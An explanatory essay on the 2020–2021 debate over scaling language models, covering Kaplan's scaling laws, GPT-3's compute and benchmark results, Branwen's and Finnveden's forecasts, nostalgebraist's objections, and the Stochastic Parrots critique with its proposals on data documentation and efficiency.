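# The scaling hypothesis and the case against ever-larger language models, 2020–2021

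## What did "bigger" mean for a language model in 2020?

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that neural networks become more capable and more general mainly by being made larger and trained on more data with more computing power. Versions of the idea are decades old, but it became widely disputed after May 2020, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), and a few other essayists argued that still larger training runs would keep producing more capable and more general models (the scaling bet). Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that putting the effort into curated data, efficiency and other methods would serve language technology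 better (the critics' bet). Both camps talked about size, which could mean any of several quantities that don't always increase together.

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system that learns to predict strings. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next or, in some designs, fill a gap in the middle. Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were using such models in speech recognisers. Nearly all the models in this dispute are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Bender and colleagues note that adding parameters had not noticeably improved LSTMs, an earlier type of network, whereas transformers kept benefiting from larger architectures and more text.

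### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Parameters (N) are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Their count depends almost entirely on the network's shape. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives it as roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula yields about 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion.

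Tokens (D) are the word pieces that the model processes in training. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged 1.4 tokens. In calculations of training compute, D counts every token processed, so a page used twice counts twice.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and for these models a simple rule gives it:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

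The six comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, but Brown and colleagues put that part at typically under 10% of the total for the models they compared. The usual unit of training compute is the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

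Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one in ten chance would have a loss of 2.3, and at one in five the loss would be 1.6. Loss can't reach zero, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, consists of reducing the loss.

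### The scaling laws of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a large number of transformers and recorded how the loss depended on size. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers), and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The results followed power laws, which are straight lines when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. As long as no other factor was the bottleneck,

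$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = (C_c/C)^{0.050}$$

where the constants with a subscript c depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. Halving the loss through parameters alone would take a model some 9,000 times larger. The paper implied that progress would be expensive but regular. The lines showed no bend at the upper end of the range, and the design of the network hardly mattered. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on loss. A developer could therefore estimate how much a bigger budget would reduce the loss before spending it.

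The paper also told developers how to divide that budget. Its answer was N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27, meaning that ten times more compute should go into a model about five times larger that reads only about twice as much text. The reasoning rests on a second fitted formula, for a model that stops training after S steps:

$$L(N,S) = (N_c/N)^{0.077} + (S_c/S)^{0.76}$$

The second term is the penalty for unfinished training. Its exponent is ten times the first one, so a moderate amount of training removes most of the penalty, and after that only extra parameters help much. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level where that model would eventually settle, and spend the savings on a larger model. They also found that large models reached any given loss after reading fewer tokens than small ones. "Big models may be more important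 than big data," they wrote. (Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.)

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws, and so no good way to tell where the laws would stop holding. They also noted that the equations contradicted each other if extended far enough. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, the loss predicted from compute fell below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of text. They left open whether a lower loss would make a model better at tasks people wanted done.

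### GPT-3

GPT-3 was partly a test of whether loss would keep falling along the power law found in smaller models. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture nearly unchanged and raised the parameter count from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, a factor of 117. They also trained seven smaller versions, down to 125 million parameters, and gave all eight the same 300 billion tokens, so differences between them come from model size and the compute that goes with it. The loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

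The training text grew much less than the model did. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, puts GPT-2's text at 40 gigabytes and GPT-3's at 570, a factor of 14. The larger figure covers only GPT-3's biggest source, a filtered copy of the public web archive Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from the archive, kept the pages that resembled high-quality reference texts, and removed near-duplicates. They then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

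This is already a form of curation, which means choosing what goes into the training data, by hand or with an automatic filter, instead of using whatever is on the web. Bender and colleagues wanted much more curation than this, but neither camp argued for training on completely unfiltered web text.

The compute rule can be checked against GPT-3 directly:

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

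Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 operations and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, slightly less because they used an unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. A machine that sustained a quadrillion operations a second would have needed about ten years to do this much computation.

GPT-3 drew attention for few-shot learning. Until then, the standard way to get a language model to do a particular task was fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, the user instead writes a prompt containing a few worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence. The model then continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. The prompt usually has room for 10 to 100 examples, since GPT-3 can take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

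In one of the tests, LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole passage. The best earlier system scored 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with them. Some of the test passages had leaked into the training text, but on the clean ones it still scored 86.0%. The same prompt format made the smallest of the eight models worse by almost 20%, so the benefit from examples depended heavily on size. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored only 29.9% with examples in the prompt, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 36.6%.

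### From BERT to Switch-C

GPT-3 was one in a series of rapidly growing language models. The sizes and years in the table come from the list of models in Bender and colleagues' paper. The years are those of the publications the paper cites, which can be later than a model's release. Google, for example, first released BERT in October 2018. A "dense" model uses a single set of parameters for all text.

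| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text | Multiple of BERT | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB | 1 | dense |
| MegatronLM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB | 24 | dense |
| T5-11B | Google | 2020 | 11 billion | 745 GB | 32 | dense |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB | 50 | dense |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB | 515 | dense |
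| GShard | Google | 2020 | 600 billion | not given | 1,765 | mixture of experts |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB | 4,618 | mixture of experts |

The last two rows aren't on the same scale as the others. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router selects which of them process each token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, sent each token to just one expert, the fewest possible. Switch-C has 2,048 experts per layer, so nearly all of its parameters are unused for any given token. It needs 890 billion operations to process a sequence of text, while T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters, needs 6.3 trillion. Switch-C therefore has about 140 times as many parameters but needs only about a seventh of the computation for the same text. For such a model, the N in the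 compute rule has to be the number of parameters used for each token.

The idle parameters do help, as Switch-C had a lower loss than T5-XXL after 500,000 training steps (1.043 against 1.095). But Fedus and colleagues also built Switch-XXL, which has a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and uses roughly ten times the computation per token, and its loss was lower still, at 1.008. The figure of 1.6 trillion parameters therefore gives little idea of how Switch-C compares with GPT-3. Leaving parameters idle saves only computation, because the operator still has to hold every expert in memory, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

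Even dense models with the same number of parameters can take different amounts of compute to train. According to Brown and colleagues, the largest version of BERT and a later model called RoBERTa-Large both have 355 million parameters (slightly more than the table lists), but RoBERTa-Large processed eight times as many tokens and so took eight times the compute. It took about as much compute to train as the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, which is more than seven times as large.

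Meanwhile, some developers were making models smaller. One method was distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named and developed the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The standard example from this period is DistilBERT, a student of BERT with 66 million parameters.

The dense models that followed GPT-3 went further than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1 at 178 billion parameters, Gopher at 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG at 530 billion. The first two trained on 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, and the third on 270 billion. For most of these two years, a "bigger" model in practice meant one with more parameters, trained on roughly the same amount of text.

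### January 2020 to December 2021

- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws.
- May 2020: OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, and Branwen began *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response. (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the paper.)
- January 2021: Fedus and colleagues at Google described Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters.
- February 2021: The workshop report on large language models recorded that several participants expected the gains from scale to continue well beyond GPT-3.
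- March 2021: Bender and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.
- August 2021: The Israeli company AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1, slightly larger than GPT-3.
- October 2021: Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, three times the size of GPT-3.
- December 2021: Rae and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher and evaluated models of up to 280 billion parameters on 152 tasks.

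## What did the pro-scaling essays predict after GPT-3?

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, the best-known case for the scaling bet, is dated 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out. Branwen first published it in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and later moved it to its own page, which he has kept editing. The opening summary mentions people experimenting with GPT-3 through OpenAI's limited public access, so he wrote that part no earlier than the summer. He wrote a passage on rival laboratories about "a quarter year" after GPT-3, and he dated other updates to October and December 2020. An appendix on agency discusses SayCan, a robotics system from 2022, and one bracketed note is from October 2025. The main argument and the forecasts date from 2020.

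Not everyone who predicted that scaling would work was happy about it. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical post from the same online circle, describes Branwen as perhaps the best-known promoter of the idea that scaling is something to worry about.

### Why would a bigger model stop memorising?

Branwen starts from what he calls the "blessings of scale". He argues that neural networks learn faster, more stably and more generally when they are bigger and have more data and harder problems, whereas in most research small problems are manageable and large ones are hopeless. One of his examples is CoinRun, a video game for testing learning agents. Agents that practised on a few hundred levels learned each level separately and got worse at other levels. With thousands of levels, they began to cope with ones they had never seen. His main example is GPT-3's few-shot learning, because OpenAI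 had added nothing to the design to produce it.

His explanation is tentative, and he notes that researchers were still debating the question. He suggests that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models, each of which fits the training text in a different way. Some only memorise the text. These are the easiest to learn, so they dominate early in training, and a network that is too small or is trained too briefly keeps relying on them.

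For example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would occupy. With little data, the stored sums are good enough. But web text contains far more sums, so the list would have to keep growing, while the procedure stays the same size and also gets unfamiliar sums right. Past some point, the simplest model that predicts the text well is one that adds. Branwen extends this reasoning to few-shot learning. The web contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method for picking up a task from its context eventually requires less capacity than learning every task separately. He supposes that GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to learn such a method.

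This explains how a switch from memorising to generalising could happen, but it gives no way to calculate the size at which a particular ability would appear.

### What is in the last fractions of a bit?

The switch matters only if predicting text requires useful abilities. Branwen's "pretraining thesis" is that it does. He argues that people's writing depends on logic, causes, physical common sense and guesses about what others are thinking, so a model has to capture all of these to predict writing well enough. He illustrates the idea with the loss per character, measured in bits (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). His rough figures come from his experience with small networks that predict one character at a time.

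| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing: every character code is equally likely |
| 5 | how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | spelling, common words, punctuation |
| under 3 | which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | some sentences make sense |
| 1 to 2 | text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | human performance |

The later stages barely change the average loss. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing about pronouns and guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the penalty is only about 0.014 bits per character, yet no human reader would miss the mistake. Having a dead character talk ten sentences after being killed off is a rarer error, and Branwen puts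 its penalty below a ten-thousandth of a bit. The reasoning that people care about therefore accounts for only the last small part of the loss, and a model learns it only after learning everything easier. He compares this to human lives, in which nearly everyone handles everyday actions equally well, but one bad decision among millions can put a person in prison.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also lists reasons to doubt its thesis, which Branwen admits had never convinced him. The idea reminded him of AIXI, a theoretical design that solves AI on paper but would need an impossibly large computer. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but real models might never reach that loss. The training signal for logic might be so faint that learning it takes more text than exists. The models might be far too small, or have a design that can't handle abstraction at any size. Or they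 might use all their extra capacity to memorise more facts.

He had also suspected that the loss curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and its curve showed no bend. That changed his mind, so his case for scaling rests much more on one experimental trend than on the information theory.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

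Branwen inferred the strong scaling hypothesis from the trend. It holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. On this view, a powerful AI is a weak one made bigger, much as the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. He saw OpenAI as a startup betting on this idea while everyone else dismissed it.

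He ascribed a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind. Under this hypothesis, general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which researchers have to find one at a time by figuring out how the parts of a mammal's brain work. Each part may then need enormous amounts of compute. Both hypotheses require very large computers, but they differ on how much researchers still have to invent by hand. This was an outsider's reading of the two companies, based on their publications and their staff's public statements.

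### How far would the loss fall?

The essay's most precise forecast is an extrapolation of the loss. Branwen used the curve fitted in the GPT-3 paper, with C in petaflop/s-days:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, and 1.24 for 1,000 times as much. Branwen put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it. He asked what a further fall of about 30% would achieve, given how much that halving had achieved.

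The 3.3 appears to be in the wrong unit. GPT-2's perplexity on web text was about 10, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely tokens. Branwen took the base-2 logarithm of 10 and got 3.32 bits. The formula almost certainly uses natural logarithms, as OpenAI's earlier scaling laws did, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) plotted the results from the GPT-3 paper and put a model of about GPT-2's size at a loss of 2.2, which is consistent with natural logarithms. In matching units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different papers and probably from different test texts.

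The correction slightly helps Branwen's argument. Multiplying compute by 1,000 multiplies the loss by 0.72, whatever the unit. In his version, the next 1,000-fold increase would lower the loss much less than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. In matching units, the next fall (28%) is at least as big as the last one (25%). If a fall of that size was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, there was some reason to expect the next one to produce more.

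The comparison with people also mixes units. The human figure of 0.7 is in bits per character, while GPT-3's 1.73 is in natural-log units per token. That converts to 2.5 bits per token, and a token covers about four characters of English, so GPT-3 was already at roughly 0.6 bits per character. This suggests that 0.7 is a poor marker for full understanding. It doesn't show that GPT-3 predicted text better than people do, because the texts differ and an older estimate for people that Branwen quotes runs from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

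In a footnote, Branwen made another estimate. He guessed from patchy results on other tests that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human. By the formula, closing that gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He put the price at $10 trillion in 2020, falling to about $1 billion by 2038 if the cost of reaching a given performance kept halving every 16 months. If peak compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run of that size would come in 2027. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and thought the 2027 date was a good reason to expect the compute trend to break.

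### Which of Branwen's predictions could be checked?

Besides the loss figures, the 2020 text makes several forecasts that later events could confirm or refute:

- Models with trillions of parameters would be both feasible and useful, on budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. (He put GPT-3's training at about $5 million.)
- Many benchmarks would "fall" by 10 trillion parameters. He named WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and said he was eyeballing the graphs.
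- Developers would go well past a tenfold increase, to 100 or 1,000 times GPT-3. The text doesn't specify whether that means parameters or compute.
- Large models trained on raw data would become vital components of other AI systems.
- Few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, and an "arms race" was unlikely.

These predictions are more specific about money and size than about abilities. They don't specify a score for "fall". Branwen asked what larger models would learn and answered "I don't know". In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had been willing to go on record with specifics either.

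He was most confident in his forecast about the organisations. He wrote that Google and DeepMind had the hardware and the money but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In October 2020 he noted that nobody had trained another dense model larger than 17 billion parameters since GPT-3. This forecast proved his least accurate, and in his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he described both laboratories as prioritising scaling.

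### Would anyone build it?

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, feared that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. He feared that the world was in an "overhang", meaning that people had long had the means to build transformative AI without noticing, and that when somebody tried, the result would be far more capable than anyone expected.

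Jones was responding to *Developmental Stages of GPTs* (July 2020), in which the pseudonymous writer orthonormal had suggested that a hardware overhang was now at least less likely, presumably because developers who already use most of the computing power they can afford have little left for a sudden jump. Jones thought they had a great deal left. Branwen agreed, since GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of particle physics or the military. They disagreed about whether companies would act. People could check the overhang estimate in 2020 by looking at hardware and budgets, but they could only guess what executives would do.

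### How close were the benchmarks?

Finnveden's essay took a quantitative approach to a question that Branwen had judged by eye. He started with the few-shot scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, in 11 categories of test, and rescaled them so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. He plotted the scores against loss rather than parameters because all eight models had been trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed according to the scaling laws of the time. He then used those laws to estimate how many parameters and how much data and compute a lower loss would require.

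To extend the trends, he fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves that flatten near the top. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, and thought the S-shaped curves were more likely to be too pessimistic.

Most categories improved at similar and fairly steady rates. Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions, because small models made no progress and scores then rose sharply in larger ones. Another exception was ANLI, a set of questions people had written to fool earlier models, where only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to improve. Finnveden thought the next 100-fold increase in compute was unlikely to be enough to beat many of the benchmarks, and he warned that predictions beyond that point would be shaky.

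He also considered whether developers would run out of training text. Common Crawl, the largest public source, held slightly more than a trillion tokens. Google Books had over 40 million titles, which at 90,000 words each would add about 4 trillion words of better quality. He thought that with enough financial incentive, developers could gather at least ten times as much text from all sources as Common Crawl held.

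Finnveden expected that a model near the top of all these benchmarks could quite easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling, or looking up and summarising papers, but would remain much worse than people at many important tasks. His claim is more modest than Branwen's, and his method can be rerun, as he did in two follow-up posts on newer models. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* later found in a back-test that combined benchmark scores were moderately predictable from compute, and individual tasks less so.

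### Does a lower loss make a model smarter?

Some of the most detailed objections came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer and heavy user of the models, who ran a blog bot on GPT-2 and later on larger models. By 2021 the bot had written about 80,000 posts. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, written in late May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and asked what the few-shot results were supposed to show. The prompt in the arithmetic tests contained 50 worked sums, and the objection was that a model that can add shouldn't need the last one after seeing the first 49. In one of the graphs in the GPT-3 paper, going from no examples to one improved the scores, but further examples did very little.

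In the comments under the post, nostalgebraist and a reader called dxu disagreed about how to read the curves. Nostalgebraist saw scores on many tasks levelling off by 175 billion parameters, well short of what fine-tuning achieved. Dxu saw tasks on which scores stayed flat as models grew and then jumped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance was flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters and rose at 175 billion, which nostalgebraist considered noise. There were too few models to settle the disagreement, with eight in total and only one at the top of the range.

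In a later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of his criticism of the GPT-3 paper. He withdrew his claim that it was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020, and admitted he hadn't realised that OpenAI seriously meant people to use models through prompts.

By the following year he had a clearer idea of where he and the enthusiasts parted ways. He wrote *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) in July and published it unfinished in November, signed "nost", with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it. He reduces the enthusiasts' argument to four steps, and credits roughly the same argument to Branwen and to "bmk", the online name of the researcher Leo Gao, among others:

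1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss without any new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. The loss may keep falling until only the real randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. It would have to be able to continue an advanced mathematics textbook, for instance, or both sides of a debate between leading economists.
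4. The loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted everything except the last step. A falling loss might eventually lead to general intelligence, he argued, but that doesn't tell us how much compute it would take. The scaling laws are important if a noticeable gain takes ten times more compute, but not if it takes 100 more powers of ten. The abilities people care about might also all lie within a range of loss too small to measure. Branwen's own account is open to this objection because he had placed reasoning in the last and smallest fractions of a bit, which take the most compute to gain under a power law.

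The enthusiasts' evidence for the last step was that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. Results from prompts don't clearly show this, because a prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the writer has in mind, and larger models get better at both. Nostalgebraist wanted a cleaner test, such as fine-tuning, in which training directly rewards the model for using the ability, as food at the end of a maze rewards a mouse. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. Either the prompts badly understated what GPT-3 could do, or a 500-fold increase in size had improved performance very little.

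There was evidence that prompts understated GPT-3's abilities. The pseudonymous writer janus had tried to reproduce GPT-3's translation results and found that when the model failed without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. It might produce a blank line or repeat the French. GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples mostly made clear that a translation was wanted. In a comment under nostalgebraist's essay, janus added a test of sorting five whole numbers. GPT-3 got 28% right from a plain description and 50% with ten examples, but 76% with no examples and a request laid out like Python documentation. If the layout of a request can matter that much, few-shot scores are a poor measure of how much a model gained from scale, and could easily hide a large gain.

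Nostalgebraist thought that scale improved all of a model's abilities slowly and together, because training penalises a model most heavily for its worst predictions and extra capacity therefore goes first to whatever it is worst at. In his view, larger models go on for longer before writing something absurd, but what they then write is just as absurd. His example was a GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and is later alive in hospital. He predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language without being smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and little would come of their abstract reasoning. He expected less from scale than Branwen did, and his prediction was at least as definite as any on Branwen's list.

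Before publishing, he added notes that weakened the case. A method called P-tuning had brought GPT models level with BERT models of similar size on a standard set of tests, which offered a better way to find out what the models knew. In early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, performance on some tasks jumped at around 100 billion parameters, though he had written that such jumps hardly ever happened.

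The best reply to nostalgebraist came from janus, who agreed that prediction improves smoothly but argued that ability doesn't have to. Suppose a task takes 100 steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Gradual improvement in each prediction can therefore make a useless model reliable quite abruptly. nostalgebraist replied that he hadn't thought of this, and that it might explain why the ability to do arithmetic had appeared so suddenly. He added that it applies only while the success rate per step is passing through the right range, and nobody in 2021 could say which tasks were close to that range.

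## What did the ethics critics propose instead of larger models?

Nostalgebraist doubted that a lower loss would make models much smarter. Bender and colleagues accepted that larger models scored better, and asked what researchers were giving up to build them. The shorthand "bigger is not better" overstates their position. They ran no experiments, so they had no direct comparison between scaling and any other method. Their paper reviews other people's findings, then advises researchers on how to choose projects. The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a language model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper concerns the harm that can follow when readers mistake a model's text for a person's, and the argument about research paths is shorter.

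In late 2020 Google asked Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She said she would plan her departure unless the company explained itself, and on 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she was fired. Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later, as Sánchez García and Gasser recount in their magazine article *Stochastic Parrots*. The published paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and omits three other authors, whom Bender named in a talk in September 2021.

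### What did they concede about size?

Much of the paper's history of language models describes gains from size. In 2007 Brants and colleagues built an English model from 1.8 trillion short word sequences, and translations from Arabic improved steadily as they increased the training text beyond 13 million tokens. Bender and colleagues also cite ELMo, a network that learned from raw text before researchers applied it to particular tasks. On one such task, working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a system with ELMo needed only 1% of the labelled examples to match a system without it that used 10%. BERT's developers found that larger versions always scored higher on GLUE, a set of tests of English.

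Large shared models could even help languages with little text. A version of BERT that learned 104 languages at once did better on three basic tasks, in four such languages, than models that had learned each language separately from a similar amount of text. (Single-language models with more text or a more specialised design generally beat it.)

Bender and colleagues expected models to keep growing as long as growth went together with better performance. They remarked that the old saying "there's no data like more data" seemed to be true once again, but they didn't forecast where the gains would end. In her talk, Bender described the history as a cycle in which more data and bigger models raise scores until the scores stop improving, and researchers then move to a new architecture. This implies that transformers would level off too, but her slides give no date or size. Rising scores alone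 wouldn't refute the critics, who objected to the downsides of the gains and the direction of the research.

### Down the garden path

The central argument about research paths concerns opportunity cost, the value of what researchers would otherwise have done. After BERT appeared, researchers put a great deal of work into measuring how well it and similar models did on tests of language understanding, and into writing harder tests once the models had beaten the old ones. Bender and colleagues sampled papers published since 2018 at three leading language technology conferences and found that about 26% cited BERT. They thought this work took time away from developing methods designed to capture meaning, and from building technology for more of the world's languages with datasets small enough for people to curate carefully.

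The critics doubted that higher test scores brought the field closer to machines that understand language. Their doubts came from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller that treats a language as a system pairing forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model's training text contains only the forms, so Bender and Koller argued that the model has no access to meaning, however well it does on a test.

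Experiments also provided evidence that the scores were misleading. Some tests contain accidental clues. If the right answers include the word "not" more often than the wrong ones, for instance, a model can score well without following the question. Bender and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers removed such clues from the test data, and they conclude that models had been relying on them. They ask whether researchers have learned how to build real understanding from a large model that can "cheat its way through" such tests, or have been led "down the garden path".

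How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants. The critics quote the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who argued in 2004 that people who use language models for most tasks must either make assumptions known to be false or give up on theoretical insight and treat the models as "just some convenient technology". A company that sells translations can do without theoretical insight, but giving it up is a serious loss for someone who wants to know how language understanding works.

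The evidence for the opportunity cost is thin. A paper that cites BERT may be about something else and use it only as a ready-made component, so the 26% shows how popular BERT was, not how much work it displaced. To show an opportunity cost, the critics would also need to estimate what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere, but they say only that it is "far from clear" that all this work helps. BERT is also an awkward example for a paper about size because it is tiny beside GPT-3, and part of the complaint is about language models of any size.

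### How much data is too much?

The most definite proposal, from Bender and colleagues, is that developers should budget for documentation when they plan a dataset, and collect only as much text as they can document thoroughly within that budget. Otherwise they build up "documentation debt", where the data is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, people can't trace a model's faults to the text that caused them, or hold anyone to account. In Bender's slides, this rule appears directly under the question "How big is too big?", so it is the closest thing to an answer to the question in the paper's title.

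The documentation should record why the developers chose the data, how they collected it, and who might use the resulting model or suffer from its mistakes. In a question-and-answer session published in January 2022, Bender described her earlier scheme, "data statements", which covers the speakers, the situation in which they produced the language, and the people who labelled the data.

The rule sets no number, so how much data it allows depends on what "thoroughly" means. GPT-3's training run processed 300 billion tokens, or roughly 214 billion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 7,000 years to read that much. If thorough documentation means that someone has looked at every page, the rule forbids anything close to GPT-3. If it only requires a description of each source and filter, a well-funded laboratory could document a very large dataset. The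 critics cite archival practice as an example of the resources they have in mind, which suggests something closer to the stricter reading.

The critics also wanted developers to select text for a dataset with a particular task in mind, instead of collecting everything and then removing what looks bad. One reason is that more text from the same places adds little variety. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another reason is that automatic filters remove text nobody intended to remove. The developers of the web collection used for Switch-C discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. Bender and colleagues point out that this must also have removed pages by and for gay and transgender people.

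The critics' remaining advice was about what to do before building a model. They wanted researchers to weigh the financial and environmental costs before choosing a project, and to talk to the people the system would affect. They also recommended a "pre-mortem", a business exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed, works backwards to possible causes and considers other plans. They wanted all this done early because researchers who are already committed to an idea are less likely to change course when they see evidence of harm. A team could follow all of this advice and still decide to build a large model.

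### Efficiency as a research result

For their advice on computing costs, the critics drew on an existing campaign. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, had proposed that the field judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They used the name "Red AI" for work that in effect buys better results with enormous amounts of computation, and they broke down the cost of a result R like this:

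$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \times D \times H$$

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of times the developers train a model while searching for good settings. For a dense language model with tokens as the examples, E is about 6 × N operations in training, so the formula becomes the compute rule for a single run, 6 × N × D, multiplied by the number of runs. Schwartz and colleagues complained that papers often underreport H, so the published compute figure for a model can leave out much of the computation used to develop it.

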